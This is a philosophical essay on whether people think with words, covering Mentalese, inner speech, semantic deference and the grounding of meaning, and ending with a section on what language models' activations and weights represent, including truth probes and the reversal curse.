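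Christopher Gauker's example of the German word *Gewohnheit* helps to compare the two views. The word covers both habits and customs, so an English translator who reads that praying before meals is a family's *Gewohnheit* has to choose between them. On Harman's view, the German speaker thinks with *Gewohnheit* and need not have chosen. Fodor can say that she has a Mentalese symbol that covers both. But he holds that the inner code is common to the species, so English speakers must have this symbol too, along with symbols for all the other distinctions that some language draws and English does not. That is possible, but it requires a very large innate stock of symbols.

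Many people would side with Harman because they notice themselves thinking in words. This inner speech is common. In a study published in 2008 by the psychologists Christopher Heavey and Russell Hurlburt, students wore beepers and noted what was in their minds at each beep. They described inner speech at about a quarter of the beeps, though some students never described any.

Edouard Machery argued in 2005 that inner speech is no evidence about the format of thought. Suppose Ada silently says to herself, "I must buy coffee." She has an auditory image, rather like hearing the words. The words are what the image represents, whereas sententialism is a claim about what thoughts are made of. Someone can imagine a sentence without thinking in one, just as someone can imagine a trumpet call without thinking with a trumpet. Ada's image could be the effect of a thought in Mentalese, or of one in no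 language at all. Inner speech may still help her think, for example by keeping coffee in her mind until she reaches the shop, but we can't use it to decide whether Harman or Fodor is right.

### Whether public meaning comes from private thought

Fodor's view fits a common account of how English words get their meanings. On this account, inner symbols first get their meanings from their causes, functions or roles, and English words then get theirs from the inner symbols of the people who use them. In *Three Views of Language & the Mind* (2003), Jeffrey Speaks calls this the private language picture and rejects both parts of it. He argues that none of the main attempts to say what gives an inner symbol its content succeeds, and that public words do not get their meanings from inner symbols.

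Speaks instead proposes a communitarian view, on which what people believe depends on what they perceive, what they are disposed to do and, if they belong to a community of speakers, what sentences mean in that community. The relevant dispositions include dispositions to use those sentences. Ada's belief that whales are mammals could thus consist partly in her readiness to assert an English sentence that already has that meaning. Dogs can still have beliefs, because perception and action are enough for some beliefs.

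Existing theories of inner meaning fail, but a better one may still be possible. Communitarians also have to explain what makes public sentences meaningful. If they appeal to what speakers believe, their account becomes circular, because it explains belief partly by public meaning. Speaks recognises this danger and claims only to show that a communitarian account is possible.

Even if he is right, much of Field's formula could still hold. Ada would accept a sentence, and the sentence would mean that whales are mammals, but it would have this meaning in her community instead of just "for her". Accepting a sentence could still be a plain causal fact, unless accepting a sentence requires understanding it.

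### A word the pupil cannot explain

Ada's teacher told her class that Cicero's prose is full of synecdoches. A synecdoche is a figure of speech that uses a part to stand for the whole or the whole for a part, as when a captain calls for all hands on deck. Ada understood only that a synecdoche was some figure of speech, but she trusted her teacher, wrote the sentence down and repeated it in an exam. This example comes from Recanati's *Deferential Concepts* (2000).

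If a word's meaning depended entirely on how Ada herself used it, she would not have believed what her teacher did. From "This is a synecdoche" she could infer only "This is a figure of speech", which follows equally well from "This is a metaphor". Her word would therefore have meant something much vaguer than her teacher's, and her exam answer would have been true even if Cicero had used only metaphors.

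Dan Sperber thinks that pupils in this position do not yet think *with* the word. In Sperber (1997), in *Intuitive and Reflective Beliefs*, the pupil is Lisa, who has only ever used "Sun" as the name of one particular thing. Her science teacher says that there are millions of suns in the universe. Sperber suggests that the inner language has something like quotation marks, and that Lisa stores a sentence of roughly this form:

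- The teacher, who is to be trusted on such matters, said that there are millions of "suns" in the universe.

This whole sentence is in her belief box, where she can use it as a premise. She can infer that there are millions of things the teacher calls "suns", and she can guess that they are like the Sun. But the part about millions of suns is in the box only as part of the larger sentence, which gives her grounds for accepting it. Sperber calls her belief in that part *reflective*, in contrast with *intuitive* beliefs, which are in the belief box on their own.

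People who trust a speaker often take what the speaker said out of its quotation marks and simply believe it. For example, a traveller hears from a railway employee that the last Sunday train to Oxford leaves at 11:45, and months later he remembers the time but not who told him. Lisa can't remove the quotation marks, because she has no symbol for suns in general to put in place of the quoted one. Sperber adds that reasoning freely with half-understood sentences would be risky, since contradictions could arise unnoticed.

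At first, then, Lisa only *mentions* her new word in her thinking, as an English writer might put a foreign word in quotation marks without knowing what it means. With practice this can change. In Cognition and Culture's *Believing Maurice Bloch on doubting, doubting him on believing*, Sperber describes a child who learns that there are negative numbers. They do not fit her idea of numbers, but she accepts them because her teacher says so. After enough exercises she uses them without thinking of the teacher.

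The anthropologist Maurice Bloch replied that half-understanding is everywhere. He puts compost on his cabbages without a second thought, but if they fail to grow, he can't explain how compost helps, and he can't follow a biochemist friend's explanation. Sperber answers that people need to understand an idea only well enough for ordinary purposes. Most people use the word "know" quite reliably without having solved any philosophical puzzles about knowledge. But purposes vary, and Ada's grasp of "synecdoche" was good enough for her exam. There may be no moment when a word stops being a quotation and becomes part of the language she thinks in.

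### Borrowing the teacher's meaning

François Recanati agrees that something like quotation goes on in Ada's head, but he thinks it gives her a belief about synecdoches. In his view, she makes a new inner symbol from the word she heard, and that symbol refers to whatever her teacher's word refers to.

He compares such symbols with "I" and "you". A doctor tells a patient, "You have arthritis", and the patient tells her husband, "I have arthritis." Both words refer to the same woman, but by different rules. Ada's symbol and her teacher's likewise refer to the same figure of speech in different ways. The rule that determines what Ada's symbol refers to involves her teacher, but her belief is about Cicero and synecdoches, not her teacher.

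Keith Donnellan had suggested a more cautious description of a patient who doesn't know what arthritis is, on which she believes only that she has an ailment *called* "arthritis". That is a different belief from the one Recanati describes. Suppose doctors had used "arthritis" as a word for measles, and the patient had the same painful joints and no measles. She would have had arthritis but nothing called "arthritis", so the belief Recanati describes would have been true and the one Donnellan describes would have been false.

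On Recanati's account, this kind of borrowing has to end with somebody who does not borrow. If everybody used "synecdoche" only to mean whatever someone else meant by it, the word would refer to nothing. This also bears on language models, since they learn words from human text. Andrew Woodfield objects that people sometimes rely on others who rely on others, with no clear end. Recanati replies that such cases may involve another kind of deference. Most people can recognise water and need chemists only to tell them its hidden nature, so they already have a concept of water. But someone who can't tell an elm from a beech depends on other people for the word "elm" to apply to one kind of tree rather than another.

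Tyler Burge had gone further in "Individualism and the Mental" (1979), where he argued that a person can have a concept through the community, even while misunderstanding it. His patient has had arthritis for years and has many true beliefs about it, but he also thinks that it has spread to his thigh. Arthritis affects only joints. Burge's argument runs roughly like this:

1. When the doctor explains this, the patient accepts the correction and agrees that he was wrong.
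2. So his belief was about arthritis all along, since otherwise it would not have been false.
3. Now suppose that his body and his inner history had been exactly the same, but that everyone around him used "arthritis" for a wider range of ailments, including the one in his thigh.
4. He would then have had a true belief about that wider range of ailments, and no beliefs about arthritis.
5. So what he believes depends partly on how other people use the word.

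De Brabanter and Leclercq (2013), in *From Semantic Deference to Semantic Externalism to Metasemantic Disagreement*, call the patient Bert and stress that he will admit to having meant "arthritis" in its standard medical sense. He does not claim that he was right according to a private meaning. Bert presumably went to the doctor to find out about his arthritis, and if he had meant something else by the word, the doctor would not have answered his question. This counts against a critic who says that Bert is being polite, or that he has changed his meaning to suit the doctor.

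Bert does not seem to keep "arthritis" in quotation marks. He reasons with it freely and would be surprised to learn that he didn't know what it meant. This is why Woodfield thinks Recanati's borrowed symbol fits only people who knowingly use a word they don't understand. Mastery of a word comes in degrees, and Woodfield doubts that the same device explains them all, though Recanati had allowed for a continuum between borrowed and normal use. *Ascriptions with an Attitude* (Villanueva Fernández 2006) draws a distinction about utterances that seems more helpful here. In deliberate deference, speakers take a word's meaning from how a particular person or group talks. In default deference, they simply speak their language, and its ordinary rules determine what their words mean. Ada defers deliberately when she has her teacher in mind, and Bert defers by default.

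The two kinds of deference can give different results. Suppose that Ada's teacher mistakenly used "synecdoche" for metaphors. If Ada's symbol refers to whatever the teacher's does, she believed something about metaphors. If it takes its meaning from English, she believed something about synecdoches. Recanati allows the borrowed meaning to come from a community as well as from one person, so he could accept either answer. Most pupils would probably check a dictionary and conclude that they had been taught wrongly, which suggests that they treated the teacher as a source of English and not as the final authority on it.

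### Betting on a sentence

Daniel Dennett, who ascribes beliefs by interpreting a creature's behaviour as a whole, would describe Ada's state differently. In "How to Change Your Mind" (1978), he developed an idea of Ronald de Sousa's and distinguished beliefs from *opinions*. An opinion is a commitment to the truth of a particular sentence, rather like a bet on it, so only creatures with a language can have opinions, though dogs have beliefs.

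Ada clearly had an opinion about Cicero. She would defend the sentence against a classmate, and she risked some exam marks on it. But she lacked most of the dispositions of somebody who believes what it means. She could read a page of Cicero containing five synecdoches without noticing any. *Proper Beliefs and Quasi-Beliefs* (Moya and Grimaltos, 2013) similarly argues that a person can consider a proposition true without properly believing it.

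On this account, Ada can take on the sentence without yet understanding it. Its truth still depends on what "synecdoche" means in English, because she has bet on an English sentence. This is awkward for sententialists, because Ada's opinion is the clearest case so far of a person storing a sentence and relying on its truth, yet Dennett contrasts it with belief. Sententialists can answer that an opinion concerns a public sentence, while Ada's beliefs are in Mentalese. Harman can't easily give this answer, because for him the public sentence is the one she thinks with. He would have to say that she stores it but can't yet do enough with it, so that opinion and belief differ in functional role.

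### Deference as a thought and as a cause

On Recanati's account, internalising a word seems to be a semantic matter, because Ada's new symbol stands from the start for whatever her teacher means. If she makes the symbol by thinking about the teacher's use of the word, she has to think about the teacher and the word, so her relation to the symbol is partly intentional.

But Ada couldn't have acquired all her words this way, since she needed other symbols to think about the teacher and the word. It is also hard to believe that when she was learning "dog" at two, she had any thoughts about what her parents meant by it, so at that age she could defer only by default.

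In lectures in 1970, Saul Kripke described how a name passes from one speaker to the next, so that people today can refer to somebody who died long ago and about whom they know almost nothing. He required each new speaker to intend to use the name for the same person as the speaker they learned it from. Somebody who hears of Napoleon and calls a pet aardvark "Napoleon" lacks this intention and has started a new name with the same sound. If everyone who learns a word needs such an intention, then every link in the chain contains an intentional relation as well as a causal one.

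A two-year-old probably needs less than this. She gets the word "dog" from her parents, says it in much the same circumstances as they do, and changes how she uses it when they object to her calling a cat a dog. We can describe all of this in terms of causes. The aardvark's owner fits this description much less well, because nothing that historians say about Napoleon would change how he uses the name for his pet.

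A remaining difficulty is that people also accept corrections that have nothing to do with meaning. Ben might stop saying "Whales are fish" after talking to a zoologist, much as Ada might stop calling metaphors synecdoches after talking to her teacher. We would normally say that Ben learned something about whales, while Ada learned what a word applies to. It is hard to tell these cases apart without already knowing what their words mean. But a causal theorist may not need to. Ben and Ada both got their words from a community and changed their use of them under its influence, and that might be enough to connect a word with what it refers to in the community.

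If so, deference belongs to Field's second condition. It helps explain why a symbol means what it does, but it doesn't change what it is to have the symbol. Burge's method of argument supports this. Suppose Ada has an exact double in a country where everyone uses "synecdoche" for metaphors. The two girls hear the same sounds, undergo the same changes in their brains, and write the same sentence in their exams. Ada's word refers to synecdoches and her double's refers to metaphors, although they store and use the word in the same way.

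## Whether internalisation could be a basic intentional relation

Field would say of Ada and her double that having a word is one fact and what the word means is another, and that each has a physical explanation. Nobody has found a generally accepted explanation of meaning, so one response is to stop looking for one. Perhaps when Ben takes a word for whales into his thinking, he enters an intentional relation that nothing else explains, and the rest of what he thinks depends on relations of this kind.

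### Three ways of being basic

A relation may be basic in the sense that nobody can define it in other terms. In *Analysing Content*, Schwarz denies that semantic properties are primitive in this sense. He thinks it must be possible to state in non-semantic vocabulary the general conditions under which one thing represents another. The conditions can be untidy. Schwarz would accept that someone's armchair represents the Spanish Inquisition because it reminds them of the Inquisition, or because it does so under the rules of an invented game, but not merely because the two coexist.

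A relation may also be basic because it is ungrounded, meaning that nothing else makes it hold. In *Inferentialism, Australian-Style*, David Chalmers raises the question of grounds by asking what makes it the case that he believes it is raining. A relation can have grounds even if nobody can define it. Good definitions of "chair" are hard to find, but whether something is a chair still depends on its shape and what people do with it.

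Finally, a relation may be basic because it comes before other intentional facts in the order of explanation. Bourget and Mendelovici, in *Is Intentionality a Relation?*, call intentionality original if it doesn't depend on other instances of intentionality, and derived if it does. Fodor thought that Mentalese words have original intentionality but still hoped to explain it by causes, so a relation can be basic in this sense and still have non-intentional grounds.

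### The nearest relatives of the view

Nobody seems to have defended the view that internalising an expression is basic in all three senses. It is a possible position, and several philosophers have come close to holding it.

Fodor and Ernest Lepore denied that it could be a brute fact that "dog" means dogs and not protons. They added, in a passage quoted in Gasparri's *Semantic Supervenience* (2021), that meaning might depend on something irreducibly intentional, as long as that is something other than meaning itself. A basic relation between thinkers and their words would meet this condition if it explained what the words mean.

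Wayne Davis holds that a word gets its meaning from an idea and that ideas are parts of thoughts. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he also thinks that thoughts can't be reduced to behaviour or physical states. Having one of Davis's ideas is a little like having an inner word. But it seems that the idea of red, unlike the word "red", could not have meant green, so nothing has to connect it with its meaning.

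Boghossian (2012), in *Blind Rule-Following*, even uses the word "internalization", which he takes from Kripke, but he applies it to rules. Suppose Ada has a rule of answering emails as soon as they arrive. She follows the rule if it is her reason for answering at once. If a scientist had secretly programmed her brain to produce the same behaviour, she would not be following it. Paul Boghossian argues roughly as follows:

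1. Following a rule is acting on one's internalisation of it.
2. Suppose that internalising a rule always consists in an intentional state with the rule as its content, such as an intention to answer every email at once.
3. The rule is general, so Ada has to infer what it requires now. This is an email, so she should answer it.
4. Inferring is itself a case of following a rule.
5. So Ada must also have internalised a rule of inference, from which she must infer what to do, and so on without end.
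6. So internalising a rule can't always consist in an intentional state of this kind.

Boghossian also rejects the view that Ada has internalised a rule if she is merely disposed to conform to it. People make mistakes, so their dispositions don't match their rules. A rule of logic also covers sentences too long for anyone to grasp, and nobody is disposed to do anything with those. And Ada is disposed to conform to a rule because she has internalised it, but a disposition can't explain itself. Boghossian ends by suggesting that we may have to take rule-following as primitive, though he isn't sure that this makes sense.

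He would take as primitive a general content serving directly as someone's reason, without inference. He isn't trying to explain how symbols get contents, and he sees little sense in saying that people follow rules for using Mentalese. His regress argument also rules out one version of basic internalisation, on which Ben has a word for whales because he has an inner instruction to apply it to whales.

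### Why "thinking with" is hard to define

The best argument for the view is that attempts to explain what it is to think with an expression have failed. Suppose Ben has learned a Hungarian song by heart without knowing any Hungarian. Its words are stored in his head, some of them recur, and each helps to cause the next. If that were enough, he would be thinking with Hungarian words whenever he hummed the song.

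Requiring the words to combine according to a grammar would not be enough. A friend might teach Ben a game in which he turns Hungarian sentences into others by rules about endings and word order. With practice he could play it in his head. He would then be processing the words by their form, but he still would not be thinking with them.

Ben doesn't seem to be thinking with these words, because he doesn't reason or make decisions with them. But reasoning and deciding are mental activities, and to distinguish them from the game we seem to need facts about what he believes or what the sentences mean. Crane made a similar point against Stich. Definitions of thinking with an expression therefore seem either to count mere storage as thinking or to use mental terms that themselves need explaining. A defender can conclude that we can't define the relation because it is basic.

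David Lewis answered the charge of circularity by imagining a detective who says that X, Y and Z conspired to commit a murder, and describes what each did to the others and to the victim. The detective can't describe X's part without mentioning Y and Z, but the whole story specifies three roles, and the police can check whether any three people fit them. Similarly, a theory might define believing, deciding and thinking with a word all at once, by their connections with one another, with the senses and with bodily movement. Ben's Hungarian words don't fit such a theory, since seeing rain doesn't produce the Hungarian word for rain in him, and that word never leads him to fetch an umbrella.

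Nobody has written out the whole theory, so it may be impossible in practice to define thinking with a word. But the same is true of being a chair, and thinking with a word would be basic only in that sense.

A better argument for an ungrounded relation starts from Kripke's puzzle about quaddition, a function that gives the same results as addition except for numbers too large for anyone to compute with. Everything Ada has done or could do with "+" fits quaddition as well as addition, but she surely means addition. If her having a symbol for addition is a basic fact, her use of the symbol doesn't have to determine which function it stands for. Boghossian thinks that Kripke's arguments defeat attempts to reduce meaning to something else, but not the view that meaning is irreducible.

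### Thinking with a word and thinking about it

Ada is thinking about whales when she thinks that whales are mammals, and about a word when she thinks that "whale" has five letters. If internalising "whale" were an intentional relation to the word, we would expect it to resemble the second thought. But people who think with a word are usually thinking about something other than the word.

It is even clearer with Mentalese that a belief is not about the inner sentence, since most people have never heard of Mentalese. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an inner sentence is the object of a belief only in a trivial sense. Ada's inner sentence is the means by which she thinks about something else.

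Brentano noticed another difference in a 1911 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality*. If one thing is larger than another, both must exist, but if someone thinks of something, only the thinker must exist. Ada can think of Santa Claus, but she can't have a word in her inner language unless the word exists. By Brentano's test, her relation to the word looks like an ordinary one.

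A defender can reply that internalisation is a three-term relation between Ben, the symbol W and whales, because Ben has W *for whales*. If he points at a whale with a stick, he directs attention to the whale by means of the stick. His relation to W would likewise be directed at whales by means of W. It would also pass Brentano's test, since Ada can have a word for Santa Claus, who does not exist.

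This answers the objection, but the basic relation now includes what W means for Ben, which is Field's second condition. To keep internalisation basic, the defender has to deny that it consists of two parts, having a symbol and the symbol having a meaning. The Hungarian song gives some support to that denial, since Ben has its words without thinking with them. But Field can explain the case equally well by saying that the words are in the wrong role and mean nothing to Ben.

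### The same word on Twin Earth

In 1975 Hilary Putnam described Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that its lakes and taps contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but isn't H2O. Suppose Ada has a twin there who is just like her, apart from the liquid in her body, and neither of them knows any chemistry. They use the word "water" in the same way, but when they think with it, Ada is thinking about water and her twin is thinking about the other liquid.

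If Ada and her twin have internalised the same expression in the same way, internalising it isn't enough to determine what they think, so other intentional facts can't all depend on internalisation.

The defender can say that the twins stand in different relations, because Ada has the word "water" for water and her twin has it for the other liquid. But this relation varies with the liquid in the lakes. If nothing grounds it, its close match with the local chemistry is a remarkable coincidence.

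Another reply is to let the surroundings determine reference and claim only that internalisation determines how a thinker conceives of things. In *Phenomenal Intentionality as the Basis of Mental Content*, Brian Loar distinguishes words like "water", "tiger" and "arthritis", whose reference can shift from one planet or community to another, from "and", whose reference can't. A symbol with the right role in thinking means "and" anywhere. He counts "cause" and words for spatial relations as debatable. The defender could say that internalising "and" fully determines its meaning, while internalising "water" determines only part of what Ada thinks. But the symbol for "and" gets its meaning from its role, as a functionalist would also say.

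### If meaning were a brute fact

Schwarz's argument against primitive semantic facts, in *An Argument For Type-A Materialism*, concerns the phrase "the moon". It goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose that nothing makes "the moon" denote the moon.
2. Then it is irrelevant how people use the phrase, how it entered the language and what causes them to say it.
3. So there is a possible world where all those facts are the same, but "the moon" denotes Gottlob Frege.
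4. This is absurd, and if it were possible, we could not know that we don't live in such a world.
5. So something makes "the moon" denote the moon.

If the argument works, it works for inner words too. The defender's best reply is that even basic facts can obey laws. Physicists don't explain an electron's charge by anything more basic, but laws connect its charge with how it moves. Similarly, there might be a basic law that a symbol with a certain use and history comes to stand for a certain thing. The world where "the moon" denotes Frege would break this law, and in our world we could tell what the phrase denotes from how people use it.

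The comparison with charge is weak, however. Physicists discovered the laws of charge because changing a particle's charge changes how it moves. If a word's meaning could change without affecting how anyone used it, nobody could discover which law was true. The defender would also have to say which uses go with which meanings. Causal and teleological theorists are already trying to do this, and they also hope to explain why those uses and meanings go together.

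A bolder reply is to accept that such worlds are possible. Stephen Kearns and Ofra Magidor argued in 2012 that two worlds could be alike in every non-semantic respect and still differ in what words mean. They adapted arguments that others had used to show that consciousness doesn't depend on the physical facts. Gasparri defends the usual view against them. In one of his simpler cases, "blue" means red and "red" means blue in a world otherwise like ours. Rebecca knows what the words mean in each world, and someone asks her to write down the colour of a blue mug. She writes "blue" in our world and "red" in the other, so the worlds also differ non-semantically, in the ink on the paper.

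If she writes "blue" in both worlds, then in the other world she is calling a blue mug red, and nobody there will ever notice. To answer Schwarz, anyone who accepts this would have to explain how we know that we aren't making the same mistake.

Hattiangadi (2017) argues against the usual view by assuming that being Socrates is a property over and above all of Socrates's qualities. Two worlds could then match in every quality but have a different man in the role of Socrates, and the name "Socrates" would refer to a different man in each. She presents this as one side of a dilemma, so she doesn't think her opponents can avoid the problem by including more than qualities among the non-semantic facts. But even if the name's reference depends on which man is there, use and causal history may still be relevant.

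A more cautious defender can say that what Ben's symbol means always depends on use and history, but that nobody can derive its meaning from them. Then the world where "the moon" denotes Frege is impossible, and Schwarz's argument fails against this view. This is the most plausible form of the view. But internalisation would be basic only in the sense that nobody can define it, and Kripke's puzzle about addition would return, because something about Ada's use or circumstances would have to rule out quaddition.

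### Starting from experience

Others who think something intentional is basic usually choose conscious experience, not a relation to words. Loar asks us to imagine an isolated brain that exactly duplicates our own. He finds himself imagining that it has thoughts and perceptions as well as pains, and that these represent things to it just as ours do to us, even though it may have no contact with the things it seems to be thinking about. He concludes that its states are directed at things in that they *purport* to refer, and that they do so because of what it is like to be in them. He thinks roles in reasoning also matter, but are "too blank" on their own to explain how thoughts represent things.

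Putnam accused some earlier theories of making reference magical, as if the mind could refer to things in the world without any natural relation to them. Loar avoids this charge because he agrees that external relations determine what thoughts outside logic and mathematics mostly refer to. He also admits that being able to imagine the isolated brain doesn't prove its states are directed at anything.

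Bourget and Mendelovici disagree over whether intentionality is a relation, and present their disagreement as a dialogue. One character holds that thinking about Justin Bieber is a relation to Bieber. Another objects that people also think about Santa Claus and Pegasus, and these thoughts differ even though neither exists. Being related to something far away, even causally, also doesn't seem enough to make it present to the mind. When the first character suggests that intentionality might be a primitive relation unlike any other, the second complains that he has simply invented the relation he needs. The same complaint could be made against treating internalisation as a basic intentional relation.

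The second character thinks instead that we are related to abstract contents, which exist whether or not anyone thinks of them. On a third view, having a content is an aspect of the thinker's state rather than a relation. Similarly, dancing a waltz doesn't relate the dancer to a separate thing that she dances. David Bourget has defended a relational view of consciousness, while Angela Mendelovici favours the third view. If she is right, neither ordinary thinking nor thinking with a word is an intentional relation. The view about internalisation would then have to be restated as a claim about a basic state that involves an expression.

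Pautz (2021), in *Consciousness Meets Lewisian Interpretation Theory*, also starts from consciousness, but complains that others who do so don't explain how experience gives beliefs their contents. He uses ideas from Lewis to explain this in several stages.

Adam Pautz also argues directly against the inner-sentence theory. He imagines Karl, an early human without language, who is starving and eating vanilla ice cream for the first time. For ten seconds, a fault changes Karl's inner sentences. His belief box then contains a sentence meaning that the stuff tastes horribly bitter, and his desire box contains a sentence meaning that he will have this bitter stuff in his mouth. His experiences don't change, and he goes on eating happily. On the version of the theory that Pautz considers, Karl briefly has a false belief and a bizarre desire. Pautz thinks Karl obviously still believes the ice cream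 tastes good.

The case assumes that the new sentences keep their old meanings. Pautz's reason is that people can have false beliefs only if a sentence keeps its meaning when cut off from its usual causes. But a sententialist who explains meaning by functional role can say that a sentence that takes over all of another's effects also takes over its meaning. Someone who thinks internalisation is ungrounded can't explain meaning this way. Karl might be thinking with a word for sweetness or a word for bitterness, and nothing in his experience, his behaviour or the roles of his symbols would determine which.

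In another of Pautz's cases, Karl has a detector that puts a sentence meaning "167 things are behind me" in his belief box whenever exactly 167 things are behind his head, and the sentence makes him walk forward. Pautz says Karl doesn't believe that there are 167 things behind him, because he has no way of thinking about such numbers. A sententialist can agree and require more for belief, such as the ability to infer that there are more than 166 things behind him.

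### Starting from nothing mental

Field and Lewis take nothing intentional as basic. Field explains the meanings of inner sentences, while Lewis looks for the beliefs and desires that make the best sense of a person's behaviour and experience.

Lewis's approach faces its own version of the permutation problem. If Ben's whale beliefs need only be true of *something*, a contrived interpretation could make them true of prime numbers. Schwarz suggests adding requirements of rationality. If Ben acquires suitable new beliefs while watching whales on television, those beliefs are more likely to be about whales than about primes. Schwarz also mentions a preference for natural meanings over contrived ones, which a follower of Lewis could use to explain why Ada means addition and not quaddition. One can ask why natural meanings should have this advantage, but this explanation at least doesn't depend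 on a brute fact about each symbol.

| View | What it takes as given | What it must then explain |
|---|---|---|
| Basic internalisation | A thinker's having a word for something | Why this follows use and surroundings so closely |
| Loar | Experiences that purport to refer | How outside relations add reference |
| Bourget and Mendelovici | Conscious states with contents | How these contents connect with the world |
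| Pautz | Conscious experience | How experience helps give beliefs their contents |
| Field | Physical and causal facts | What storage is, and why inner sentences mean what they do |
| Lewis | Physical and causal facts | Why one interpretation of a thinker is the right one |

Of the rival accounts, Pautz's gives words the most important role. He thinks people could have beliefs about large exact numbers or quantum mechanics only after they had an outer language. But language adds these to beliefs that people already have about colours, food and other people, so even on his account intentionality does not begin with a relation to words.

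## What the internal states of language models represent

Karl, the early human in Pautz's example, had beliefs about food before he had any words. A language model, by contrast, is trained largely on text, and anything it has besides words must come from them. Field's two steps can still be applied to it. The first is easier than it is with brains because researchers can read every number inside a model, but reading the numbers doesn't reveal what they mean.

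Suppose the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" appears many times in a network's training data. Given "The capital of France is", the network produces "Paris". Ben can also complete the lines of his Hungarian song without understanding them, so the completion doesn't show that the network represents anything about Paris, still less that it believes Paris is the capital of France. To believe this, the network needs an internal state that means that Paris is the capital of France and has the role of a belief.

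In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) distinguishes lasting beliefs, such as his belief that Paris is the capital of France, which he has even when he is asleep, from judgements he is actively making. He expects a network's lasting beliefs to be in its weights (the strengths of its connections) and its active judgements to be in its activations.

### Completing a sentence and representing a fact

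In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues looked for where the language model GPT-J stores the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. As Chalmers describes the method, they gave the model "The Eiffel Tower is in" and corrupted the activations for the tower's name, so that it no longer produced "Paris". Then they restored the original activations one point at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. Some in the middle layers had a large effect. When researchers altered the weights there so that the model produced "Rome", it also output advice to fly to Rome to see the tower.

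The alteration changed more than a single string of words, since it also affected the model's advice about flights. But it worked in only one direction. Given "Rome has a tower called", the altered model did not answer "The Eiffel Tower", although anyone who had come to believe the tower was in Rome would have.

Ordinary training has a similar defect. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (Borazjanizadeh and McClelland, 2025) discusses the "reversal curse", in which models trained on "A is B" often fail to infer "B is A". A sententialist would not expect this of a stored belief, since an inner sentence about Paris and France is the same sentence whichever one comes first in a question. The failure suggests that some of what the weights hold is closer to a habit of continuing text than to a stored sentence.

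The two researchers built a model that compresses each sentence into a single list of numbers and uses those lists to predict later sentences. On a test about fathers and sons, it learned to handle the reversed direction much faster than a comparable standard model. But the models were very small, and a list that represents a whole sentence may or may not have parts like a sentence's. The reversal curse mainly affects what models learned in training. When "A is B" is in the prompt, a model can usually infer that B is A, so activations may represent facts more flexibly than weights do.

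### Four conditions for belief

An economist who wants to know which of two things Ada thinks more likely can offer her a choice of bets. A language model can't collect its winnings, and nobody knows whether it would want them. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, therefore propose to look inside for a state that marks sentences as true or false and that the model uses in working out what to write. They set four conditions for calling such a state belief-like:

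- Accuracy. The marks should be mostly right on subjects where the model ought to have learned the truth. The location of Paris is a fair test, but whether Keynesian economics is broadly correct is not, because there is no settled answer to compare with the mark.
- Coherence. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same mark, and the denial of either should get the opposite one. The marks should also extend to combinations of sentences.
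- Uniformity. One way of reading the marks should work for cities, numbers and plants alike.
- Use. The marks should affect what the model does. Suppose it recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. If researchers push its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, it should recommend something worse, such as a newspaper.

A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree, and no single condition is enough. Researchers can test coherence without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent model will not mark both "even" and "odd" as true. However, marks that tracked what is true in some imaginary world would be just as coherent.

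Uniformity has a counterpart in sententialism, which explains all beliefs by one role that any inner sentence can have. A single mark for everything a model takes to be true would be the closest thing in a network to a belief box. But different marks in different parts of a network might all have that role. Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein treat uniformity as a practical requirement, which better methods of reading a network's internal states might make easier to meet. None of the four conditions requires the marked state to be a sentence.

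### How a truth probe works

Researchers look for such marks with a probe, a small model that detects one piece of information in another model's activations. They record the activations for many statements, label each statement true or false, and train the probe to predict the labels from the activations.

Suppose a model's activations consist of only two numbers, their average is (1, 1), and a probe has learned the weights (2, −1). For "Paris is in France" the activation is (3, 2). Subtracting the average leaves (2, 1). Multiplying by the weights and adding gives 2 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 3, which a standard formula, 1/(1 + e⁻³), turns into a probability of about 0.95 that the statement is true. For "Paris is in Australia" the activation is (0, 2), and the same steps give −3 and a probability of about 0.05. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, which researchers call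 a truth direction. In a real model it may consist of 4,096 numbers.

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained more complicated probes that were right about common facts more than 80 per cent of the time. Herrmann and Levinstein report that when they added negated statements to the tests, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent. Because the original statements contained no negations, a probe could succeed on them by detecting something other than truth, such as whether the two names in a statement belong together.

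Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, suspected that the fault lay in the models. They trained simple probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes did better than chance on none of the topics for Llama-2-7B, four for the more capable Llama-3.1-8B, and all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, though doing better than chance is a weak test of coherence. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on a network with random weights and 1 with the trained weights, so the pattern came from training rather than from the probes.

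Probe results also depend on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of four models with between 2 and 9 billion weights. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, a probe for statements like "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect from layer 4. The same kind of probe got negated statements almost exactly backwards from layer 4 to layer 10, but got them right in the middle layers. We would expect this if the network first registers whether the city and country match and only later takes account of "not". If so, it is working out the truth of a sentence from its parts.

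Probes trained on simpler statements did not always work on harder ones. One harder set had the form "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on these, while a probe trained on lists of five scored 0.82, so the information was there but in a different direction. Asking the model "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact also turned the truth direction nearly at right angles to the old one. Uniformity fails here, at least for simple probes and models of this size. Poulis and colleagues did not examine what the models wrote, so their results do not test the condition of use.

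A change in wording can make a statement's truth harder to detect in a model's internal states, even when the meaning stays the same. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) added typing errors to statements, put the words in an odd order, or translated them into French and Spanish. They trained over 2,000 probes on ten models, and included the altered statements in the probes' training data so that the probes would not fail just because the changes were new to them. True and false statements still became harder to tell apart as the text became less like the models' own training data, even for questions that the models answered correctly in their usual form.

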